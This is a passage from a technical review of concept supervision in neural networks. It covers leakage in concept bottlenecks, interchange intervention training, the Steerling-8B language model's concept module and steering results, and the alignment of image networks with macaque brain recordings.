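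If no other concept on the list separates two classes, a model without leakage can't tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists nearly always have gaps, so a useful model needs some leakage. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent bottleneck got 47.6% of species right. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts got 73.3%, and its average concept AUC was almost as high (0.937 compared with 0.939).

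Large unlabelled channels usually make corrections ineffective, as the earlier experiments with residual channels showed. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is a further loss on the label prediction, computed after setting every listed concept to its true value and leaving the unlabelled units alone:

L_int = L_Y(f(c, r), y)

Here c holds the true concept values and r the unlabelled ones. This loss trains the last layer to make good use of a correction. With a weight of 5 on the loss, correcting concepts improved the model's accuracy.

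Espinosa Zarlenga also checked which inputs mattered most for each species by comparing the five largest weights in the last layer. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same as in the independent bottleneck. Two independent bottlenecks with different starting weights shared 4.45. A model trained without the extra loss shared 2.01 with the independent one.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections. It is less convincing evidence that people can understand the model's predictions from its 22 listed concepts, because 500 unnamed values also contribute to every prediction and the list doesn't show how much. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can explain only part of any model's reasoning. However, a bottleneck without leakage at least shows everything its prediction depends on, even if the prediction is often wrong.

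The extra loss also had an effect in an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 hidden units with true concept values and scored only the species predictions. Training the network to use the concept values in these units led it to compute them there. By the end of training, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81 without being overwritten.

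### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, had already built a training method around such interventions. The designer first writes a causal model, a small program that states how the concepts should determine the output, and assigns each concept to a place in the network. Training then uses two inputs, a base and a source. It copies the activations at the concept's place from the source into the network's processing of the base. The loss compares the resulting output with the program's output after the same swap:

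L = Σ ℓ(N(base, with the concept's activations from source), P(base, with the concept's value from source))

Here N is the network, P is the program, ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs.

The paper illustrates the method with a tiny network that answers "yes" only when both of its inputs are 1. Call the inputs w for "red wing" and c for "crest", and call the answer "cardinal". The network computes

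h₁ = 0.45·w + 0.05·c

h₂ = 0.05·w + 0.50·c

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

and answers "cardinal" if the score is positive.

| Red wing | Crest | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | cardinal |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | other |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | other |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | other |

All four answers are right. According to the causal model, h₁ should hold the wing and h₂ the crest, and the bird is a cardinal if both are present.

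The base is a bird with a crest but no red wing, and the source is a bird with a red wing but no crest. The source gives h₁ = 0.45, and the base gives h₂ = 0.50. Putting the source's h₁ into the base makes the score 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "other". The program, given the source's wing and the base's crest, outputs "cardinal". The network fails the test because h₁ is supposed to describe only the wing, but a crest also adds 0.05 to it, and the score can't be positive without that contribution.

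The network now gives "cardinal" a probability of 49%, and the target is 100%. Backpropagation sends the gradient through h₂ to the base and through the copied h₁ to the source. After one update with a step size of 0.1, the wing's weight in h₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.501 and the crest's weight in h₂ from 0.50 to 0.551. The constant rises from −1 to −0.949, and the output weights rise from 1 to 1.023 and 1.026. The same swap now gives a score of about 0.13, so the network predicts "cardinal".

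Before the update, the network's answers matched the program's on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues call this percentage interchange intervention accuracy. After the update, the answers matched on all 32 swaps, and the network's answers without swaps were still correct. The unit h₁ still contains 0.05 from the crest, but this no longer changes any answer.

A side head couldn't have detected the problem, because a cut-off of 0.25 on h₁ identifies every red wing correctly both before and after the update. The side head's loss depends only on what h₁ contains, so it tests whether the concept is present. The interchange loss is calculated from the network's output after h₁ is swapped. It falls only if the later layers respond to the new value as the causal model specifies, so it tests whether the network uses the concept. It also tests the concept's meaning to some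 extent, because information about the crest in h₁ can make the output wrong after the swap.

### What the swaps achieved

In the first full experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. If it was a 5, for example, the answer was the bottom-left digit. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images but did in the test images. Geiger and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network in several ways, and every version reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images.

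| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Answer and side heads for the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and side heads | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Answer only, with parts of images swapped | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

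Side heads alone did not improve accuracy on the test images, though they helped when combined with interchange training. But interchange training's high accuracy depended on one kind of swap, which moved a digit's activations from one position in the square to another. These swaps exposed the later layers to digits in positions where the training images never showed them. Cutting and pasting parts of the images produced similar combinations of digit and position, and worked nearly as well. Much of the advantage over side heads therefore probably came from these new combinations rather than from testing whether the network uses the concept.

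A language experiment shows more clearly that a network can give the right answers without following the steps its designer intended. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the causal model included an intermediate step that compared the verb phrases. Swapping phrases between training sentences gave the language model BERT perfect accuracy on the answers but very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both close to 100% when the designers placed the intermediate step in the middle or later layers.

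Results were less clear-cut when a network had to follow written commands on a grid. For commands with new combinations of size and shape, side heads got 39.5% of action sequences right, interchange training got 65.7%, and the two together got 74.8%. For new combinations of colour, side heads did slightly better than interchange training (76.9% versus 74.1%). No method got more than 15% of sequences right when the target lay in a new direction.

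Interchange training also needs a correct causal model of the task, and the designer must decide where in the network each concept belongs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different assignments can give different results. In bird classification, giving a cardinal a waxwing's tail may produce a combination that belongs to no species, which leaves the causal model with no correct answer to use as a target.

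### After the concept loss is removed

A designer may want to use concept labels only at the start of training, as Gülçehre and Bengio did when they trained on shapes for a single pass. There is little evidence about whether the concept remains readable after training continues without the labels.

In 2026, one researcher tested this on a small scale with Domineering, a game in which one player places vertical dominoes and the other horizontal ones. A small network learned to evaluate positions on a 16 × 16 board and choose moves. Its auxiliary target was the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal moves in each of 16 regions of the board. The researcher copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one, whose added parts initially contributed nothing, and then trained the larger network without the auxiliary target.

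After training, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the target, compared with about 28% in large networks that started from random weights. Embedding a small network that had never trained on the target gave a lower figure than starting from random weights, so the difference seems to come from the target and not from the embedding.

The researcher had several doubts about this result. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the training games came from a weak player. The gap also shrank throughout training. Of two curves that fitted the data, one eventually fell to zero and the other levelled off above it. The researcher guessed that the gap would settle a little above 4 percentage points but could not rule out its vanishing. Neither kind of network represented the target well, and the probe tested only whether the representation was present,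 not whether the network used it. The researcher saw no reason to expect that the larger network was using the inherited representation in its original form.

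## A language model trained with a concept layer: Steerling-8B

A language model may have to write about anything, so no list of concepts can cover everything it needs. Guide Labs therefore designed Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to express each prediction partly through the 33,732 named concepts of Atlas and the rest through unlabelled paths. According to Madsen and colleagues, earlier models with built-in concepts were much smaller and had far fewer concepts, which makes Steerling-8B a useful test of concept supervision at a larger scale.

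### Concept bottlenecks for text

Most earlier concept bottlenecks for text were classifiers. In Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 chooses the concepts and labels each text with them, and a linear model predicts the class from those labels. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticizes this approach for not building the concepts into the language model itself. Yang describes a 2024 attempt that put a concept layer inside a language model, just before the label prediction, and warns that this placement can lose information and lower accuracy.

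In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Chung-En Sun and colleagues introduced CB-LLMs, which can classify or generate text and have a layer where each unit learns one concept. Sun's team reports that CB-LLMs work on classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples and are as accurate as ordinary models. But another language model has to propose the concepts for each task, and these lists are too narrow for a model trained on the whole web.

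### Splitting a score into concepts

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens, fills in the one with the most confident prediction, and repeats this until the block is complete. At each masked position, the last layer of the Transformer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would take the dot product of h with a vector W_y for every token y in the vocabulary, and the result would be that token's score. Guide Labs inserted a concept module between these two steps, which splits h into three parts:

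h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ kᵢ·Kᵢ and û = Σ uⱼ·Uⱼ

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector the model learned for that concept. The activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ are the equivalents for 101,196 unnamed concepts. The remainder ε, which Madsen and colleagues call the residual, is what the two sums leave out.

The score of a token is linear in h, so it splits in the same way:

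score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vector for the token "lure" is also (2, 1). The score of "lure" is then 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

| Part | Activation | Vector | Contribution to "lure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fishing" (named) | 0.9 | (1, 0.5) | 2.25 |
| "Sarcasm" (named) | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −0.10 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | (2, 0.4) | 2.20 |
| Remainder | none | (0.2, 0.25) | 0.65 |
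| Total | | | 5.00 |

If a user sets "fishing" to 0 and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score of "lure" falls by exactly 2.25. In the finished model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones contribute at each position, so a user has at most 160 concept contributions to read there.

Because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, the three parts always add up to h, whatever the concept vectors are. If training had gone badly and given "fishing" the vector (0, −3), its contribution would be −2.70, the remainder's would rise to 5.60, and the total would still be 5. The finished model therefore passes the same vector to its output layer as it would without the module. This makes the module much less restrictive than the bottlenecks in image models, where the last layer receives only the concept values. Madsen and colleagues warn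 that the split would be exact but useless if the remainder contributed most of the total, so training has to prevent this.

Guide Labs chose masked diffusion partly because it helps show which words in a prompt affected the output. A natural way to measure a word's effect is to remove it and see how the scores change. Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with masked words, so a mask can stand in for the removed word, while an ordinary language model has no such token. The company also built a search for training passages that resemble a given output. Madsen and colleagues note that this search measures similarity and does not show which passages caused the output.

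### Training the concept module

The main loss is the cross-entropy of the model's predictions for the masked tokens. Guide Labs added three auxiliary losses.

Atlas labels whole passages, so the concept loss needs one probability per passage. If k_t is a concept's activation at token t, the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the passage's masked tokens is

P = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

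If a concept has activations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at three masked tokens, P is 1 − 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.9, or about 0.71. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and the passage's label, averaged over all the named concepts. Because small activations add up, a concept with an activation of 0.01 at each of 100 masked tokens has a P of 0.63, even if it is absent from the passage. Training therefore has to push the activations of absent concepts very close to zero.

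A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out. The loss is the squared distance between û and a target, which is h minus the value k̂ would have if every named concept matched its Atlas label.

The unnamed concepts might still duplicate information that the named ones already carry. An independence loss discourages this by penalising covariance between the two parts:

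L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²·(M − 1))

Each row of Φ is k̂ at one masked token, and the matching row of Ψ is û at the same token, both with their averages subtracted. M is the number of masked tokens, d is the length of h, and ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ. The loss is zero when no entry of k̂ is correlated with any entry of û. As with concept whitening, zero correlation doesn't guarantee independence. Madsen and colleagues reply that the output layer is linear, so only linear overlap would distort the split.

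During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses updated only the weights that compute û. The concept loss and the main loss also sent gradients into the Transformer, so they determined what h contained.

Early in training, the predicted activations are unreliable, and the main loss could also push them to carry information beyond the concepts they are named for (leakage). Training therefore began with k̂ always computed from the Atlas labels, much as Koh and colleagues did in independent training. It then gradually switched to the model's own predictions, using them half the time by the later part of pretraining. The share of true labels fell to zero during mid-training, a stage of 150 billion tokens that followed the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Training also used the reconstruction target in place of û at first, then made a similar switch to û itself.

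The gradual switch from labels to predicted activations prepares the model for use, when no labels are available. By the end of mid-training, however, the main loss acted on the predicted activations at every step, so only the concept loss kept them matched to the concepts they were named after.

### What the concepts cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained masked diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models, each kind with and without the concept module. The models had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each of four compute budgets C, the researchers estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, then fitted a curve of the form a·C^α to these estimates. They also fitted a second formula to estimate the loss that a model would approach with unlimited size and data. The table gives 90% intervals for this limit in brackets.

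| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Limit without concepts | Limit with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Masked diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss of left-to-right models by about 0.87 without concepts and 0.85 with them. The models with concepts improved slightly faster, which supports the claim that the increase in loss from adding concepts does not grow with scale.

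The fitted limits, however, imply that a large enough model would do better with the module than without it, which seems unlikely because the module constrains the model. Madsen and colleagues give a likely explanation. The number of concepts is the same at every model size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only about 4% of Steerling-8B's. This raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper than it would be at larger sizes. The intervals are also very wide, especially for diffusion models with concepts.

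The target compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list for the models with concepts differ by a factor of only 31, though the paper's summary describes a range of three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. The second formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but the prediction concerns only models with concepts. Measuring the module's effect on loss at 8 billion parameters would require training a second model of that size on the same data without the module.

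Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers, most of which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They averaged the scores on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
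| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of its GSM8K score, and it comes last on the other six benchmarks together. It scored only 14.0 on GSM8K before mid-training, when Guide Labs added more mathematics to the training data, so its lead probably comes more from the choice of data than from the model's design. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 (27.9) but behind DeepSeek (37.4) and three newer models (51.7 to 55.4).

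These results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they don't show how much better it would have been without one. The difference in compute could account for much of the gap with the stronger models. The models also differ in their data and in whether they use diffusion, although LLaDA, also a masked diffusion model, scored 61.8.

Madsen and colleagues tested a true bottleneck in smaller models, with about 1 billion parameters, by removing the remainder ε so that every prediction had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. Capability fell enough that they decided to keep ε. The small loss of capability they report for the model with ε therefore depends on leaving a path around the concepts, even though the module already has more than 100,000 unnamed ones.

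### Do the named concepts do the work?

Madsen and colleagues measure interpretability in four ways. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss described above, calculated on new text. The third, concept contribution, measures how much of a token's score comes through the concepts rather than the remainder. For the fourth, concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matches the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most.

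| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A concept loss of 0.002 sounds excellent, but nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test on about 597,000 passages, Atlas's small labelling model assigned 4.93 million concepts, or about 8.3 per passage. If labels are equally common in the text used to measure the concept loss, an average concept is present in 8.3 of every 33,732 cases, a frequency p of about 0.000245. A model that ignored the text and always predicted this frequency for every concept would have a loss of

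−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

It would do even better by predicting each concept's own frequency. If a tenth of the concepts accounted for nine tenths of the labels, for example, predicting one frequency for the common concepts and another for the rare ones would lower the loss to about 0.0019. Both figures round to 0.002, the value reported for Steerling-8B, so at this precision the concept loss can't show that the model detects concepts at all. The loss did fall as the smaller models grew, so they were probably learning something from the text. Calculating a measure such as AUC for each concept separately would show how much.

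Concept contribution is easier to interpret but combines two very different things. For a token y, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the "lure" example, the named concepts contribute 2.15, the unnamed one 2.20 and the remainder 0.65, so the measure is 4.35/5, or 0.87. This is almost the same as Steerling-8B's 0.876 after mid-training, yet the named concepts account for only 43% of the total. We therefore can't infer from that score how much of the model's predictions people can read. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also understate the importance of the remainder. If the three contributions are 10, −9 and 1, the measure is 0.95, although the remainder supplies half of the token's score of 2.

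The alignment rating is better evidence that the vectors match their names. In the judge's instructions, a 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and a 4 means they mostly do, so an average of 3.77 is fairly good. During pretraining, no loss directly linked a concept's vector to particular words. One weakness of the rating is that the judge, Mistral-Small-3.1, also named the Atlas concepts. Another is that the rating covers only the words a concept promotes when active, so a concept could promote the right words but become active in the wrong passages.

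Madsen and colleagues report that all four measures improved with scale. They used the smaller models to predict the values for Steerling-8B in two ways, first from compute alone and then from the number of parameters and training tokens.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
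| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper describes Steerling-8B's independence loss as better than predicted, but it was lower only than the prediction based on compute. The other method, which fitted the small models more closely, predicted a much lower loss than Steerling-8B achieved.

The two methods also give different limits on how far the measures can improve. The fit on compute alone gives concept contribution a limit of 1.00, with a 90% interval from 0.85 to 1.00. The fit on parameters and tokens gives a limit of 0.86, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.88. According to the second fit, Steerling-8B has already reached the limit. For concept alignment, the second method gives the higher limit, 5.00 compared with 3.92. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that several of these limits are only bounds. The small models are good evidence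 that the measures improve over the range tested, but they don't show whether the improvement would continue in much larger models.

### What went wrong in pretraining

The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7, as the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that reached their hardest settings at about the same time. One raised the share of masked tokens towards 80%, which left the model little text to work from, and the other replaced many of the true concept values with predicted ones. Their smaller trial runs had not shown this problem.

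Heavy masking probably also harmed the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through pretraining and then fell by roughly a quarter. In short training runs from the final pretraining checkpoint, masking a varied share of the tokens raised the score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while continuing to mask about 80% lowered it to 28.0%.

Guide Labs made several fixes in mid-training. It discarded more of the remainder during training so that each prediction had to depend more on the concepts, chose the share of masked tokens at random, and replaced some of the web text with mathematics and code. It also changed the independence loss. The original version compared only k̂ and û, and could update only the unnamed concepts, not the Transformer. The new version adds a term that penalises covariance between k̂ and the remainder. The independence loss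 fell by 19%, and scores improved on every benchmark that Guide Labs tracked.

Instruction training undid this repair, even though it used the same independence loss. The loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863, higher than its peak in pretraining, so the separation between named and unnamed concepts was weakest in the version of the model that people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues hypothesize that concepts may differ more between a user's question and the model's answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which would make them harder to predict.

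### Steering with trained directions

Steering usually requires finding a concept's direction in a trained model, for example by comparing the model's activations on texts with and without the concept. Steerling-8B already has a vector K for every named concept. To steer towards a concept, the program scales its vector to length 1 to get a direction e, then adds γ·e to the activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards.

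The same γ would affect some concepts more than others, so the program sets γ = τ/m, where m is the most that the direction e raises any token's score and τ is the same for all concepts. For example, if m is 0.5 and τ is 5, γ is 10.

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction can make unrelated words more likely. Suppose the direction for academic publishing raises the score of "publisher" by 2 and lowers that of "breakpoints" by 1. Subtracting it does the reverse, so strong suppression may fill the text with unrelated words like "breakpoints". Steerling-8B therefore subtracts only the positive contributions from the token scores, which doesn't change the score of "breakpoints". It also pushes the activations away from the concept.

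Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each generated text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering.

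| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text, so prompting had the higher combined score. For about a third of the concepts, many of them less common, no steering strength activated the concept in the module. This is probably because pretraining had not taught the model to respond to directions added to its activations.

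Guide Labs therefore included four short phases of steering practice in mid-training. The training program added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept, and two new losses measured the model's response:

L_respond = −average of log k

L_express = −average of log q

Here k is the concept's activation at one of those tokens, and q is the total probability the model gives to a list of words characteristic of the concept. Guide Labs chose the words by lift, the measure it had used to study whether people recognised its concepts. The first loss trains the module to detect the added direction, and the second trains the model to produce matching words.

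To test the effect of practicing steering, Madsen and colleagues ran a short version of mid-training on 10 billion tokens, with and without the steering phases. The combined score was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without them. Most of the difference was in text quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Benchmark results hardly changed. Mid-training without the steering phases also improved steering, raising the combined score from the pretrained model's 1.020 to 1.088, probably because it made the model better in general.

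The full mid-training run ended with a combined score of 1.148, lower than in the short trial. The steering phases came near the start of both runs, so the benefit may have faded over the rest of training, although the two runs also used different data. The final score is still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the pretrained model, and prompting might also score higher on the improved model.

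Averages can also hide failures on individual texts. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages and the combined score are 1, although neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the score after mid-training was 0.963, up from 0.843.

The argument for trained directions is that they should work better than directions found afterwards, because the model already uses them to make predictions. These experiments compare steering only with prompting and with no steering, so they do not test that advantage. The practice phases also train the model to produce fishing words whenever someone adds the "fishing" direction. When the model later does so, this shows that the direction works as a control, but it is weak evidence that the model relies on the same direction when it writes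 about fishing without being steered.

### What the concept layer can't explain

The concept module comes after the whole Transformer. Its output can show that "fishing" added 2.25 to the score of "lure", but not how the earlier layers computed fishing's relevance. The concept loss affects those layers through its gradient, but it does not label their units. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output and does not make every part of the model understandable.

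The limit is more serious because most Atlas concepts are topics, with a few for tone and style. If Steerling-8B answers an arithmetic problem, the module might show a large contribution from a concept such as "multiplication". A user could learn from this what the problem is about, but not which numbers the model multiplied or where it made a mistake. SIM-CoT, which gave each hidden reasoning step its own target, came closer to supervising that kind of information.

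The exact split also applies only to the final calculation. Changing a concept's activation in the module has a predictable effect on the resulting scores. But Guide Labs steers by adding directions in earlier layers, and those changes pass through the rest of the Transformer before they affect the scores, so their effect can't be calculated from the table of contributions alone.

A concept's name can be misleading even when its contribution is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" activation that also carries information about gender. The module would correctly calculate how much this activation affected each word, but a user would attribute the whole effect to sports. The independence loss would not reveal the problem, because it compares the named concepts as a group with the unnamed ones and does not check what each named concept contains.

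All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, which also designed the model and chose the tests. The company has released the base and instruction-tuned models, along with what users need for attribution and steering, so other researchers can run their own tests. They could start with how well each activation detects its concept and whether it also predicts anything else. For instance, the "sports" activation might also predict gender.

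## Training for errors and judgements that people can anticipate

Understanding a network's concepts doesn't necessarily help people predict what it will do with a new input. A birdwatcher expects a classifier to confuse two similar sparrows, but not to call a robin a gull because the robin is standing on a beach. Few researchers have measured such expectations directly. Most measure how closely a network's behaviour matches people's, assuming that people expect a network to act as they would.

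### Measuring intuitive behaviour

One common test measures whether a network and people agree on which things are alike. People see three pictures, such as a falcon, a parrot and a car, and choose the odd one out. The network's odd one out is the picture that remains after pairing the two whose activations have the largest dot product. The score is the share of triplets on which the network and the people choose the same picture, and guessing gives 33.3%.

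Another test compares a network's mistakes with a person's. If each names 80% of birds correctly, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 68% of the photographs even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance matches, as it does for agreement between annotators. This calculation ignores which wrong answer each one gave, so a stricter test also checks whether they made the same mistake, such as calling a raven a crow. Researchers can also compare the network's uncertainty about each image with the time people take to answer, which shows whether the same images are hard for both.

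A third kind of test changes something that people would ignore, such as the background or the exact brightness of a few pixels, and counts how many of the network's answers become wrong. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran a test of the third kind on their concept bottlenecks. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with a different type of scene for each species. In the training pictures, for example, every robin might appear against the sky. They shuffled the pairings of species and scene for the test pictures, so the robins might all be on grassy plains.

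The table compares the results with those of the same kinds of model trained and tested on the original photographs. All figures are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | Species, original photographs | Species, shuffled backgrounds | Concepts, original photographs | Concepts, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
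| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On the shuffled backgrounds, the bottlenecks' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, although they had been higher on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds during training. If 20 species have red wings, a network that detects "red wing" from the background has to learn 20 unrelated types of place, so detecting the wing itself is simpler. An ordinary network needs to learn only one type of place for each species.

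But the background still predicts every concept in the training pictures. The species-wide vote gives all pictures of a species the same concept labels, and each species always appears in the same type of place. A network could therefore reach zero concept loss using only the background, and to learn a concept that only two species share, it would only need to recognize two types of place. The bottlenecks got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per picture, twice as many as on the original photographs. This suggests that they relied partly on backgrounds, though pasting the birds may have made the pictures harder in other ways.

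Changing the background left nearly half the birds misnamed, which a birdwatcher would not expect. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a network more robust. They also did not include an ordinary network with a concept side head in their comparison, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the concept labels or from forcing predictions through the concepts.

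The concept list itself can contain the misleading cue. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested two kinds of bottleneck on a task where waterbirds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. Both relied on background concepts. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised performance on the groups of photographs they handled worst by 0.06 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, while retraining with only the background concepts lowered it by 0.08 to 0.12. The concept names helped because someone reading the list could see which concepts described the background and remove them. The names would not reveal that a network was detecting "red wing" from the background.

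People may misjudge which concepts a network will report, even on ordinary photographs. Saralajew and colleagues found that a standard bottleneck trained on the species-wide labels agreed with crowd workers' answers for individual photographs only 81.1% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in those answers, since a bottleneck trained on the answers themselves did no better (80.0%).

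### Training a layer on recordings from monkeys

Designers can also take training targets from brain recordings. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used electrodes to record from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques as the animals viewed images. IT is a late stage of visual processing, and its activity predicts which objects primates recognise. They then trained a late hidden layer of an image network to resemble these recordings, while keeping the network accurate at recognising objects.

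The training combined a classification loss with a loss based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two representations of the same images. For images i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of their activations in the network, and Lᵢⱼ the dot product of the recorded responses, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. CKA is 1 when the two tables of dot products are proportional. Suppose a network has one unit, with centred activations of 1 for a falcon, 0 for a parrot and −1 for a car, and one recorded site in the brain has 1, 1 and −2. CKA is then 9/12, or 0.75. The loss would push the network to treat the parrot more like the falcon, since the brain site responds equally to both.

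This is deep supervision but not concept supervision, because nobody labels what each recording site responds to. CKA also stays the same when all the activations are rotated together, so the loss doesn't assign a meaning to any individual unit. It only affects which images produce similar activations in the layer.

Dapello and colleagues trained networks under many settings and measured how closely each matched the IT cortex of animals whose recordings they had not used in training. A closer match correlated strongly with closer agreement with people's behaviour in recognising objects. Networks that matched more closely were also more robust to adversarial examples. These improvements carried over to images with different statistics but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings.

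The failure to transfer to unfamiliar objects suggests that the content of the recordings mattered. If any added penalty on a hidden layer were enough to make a network less sensitive to small changes, the benefit should have extended to those objects too. The failure also limits the method's practical value, since recording from monkeys is a slow way to cover everything a network might see. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings.

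Earlier research trained the first layers of networks to match V1, an early stage of visual processing, and mainly reported better task performance and robustness. *Monkey upload* notes that V1 responds to simple features such as edges, which makes its responses very sensitive to small changes in the image. The paper instead aligns networks with several stages of the macaque visual system.

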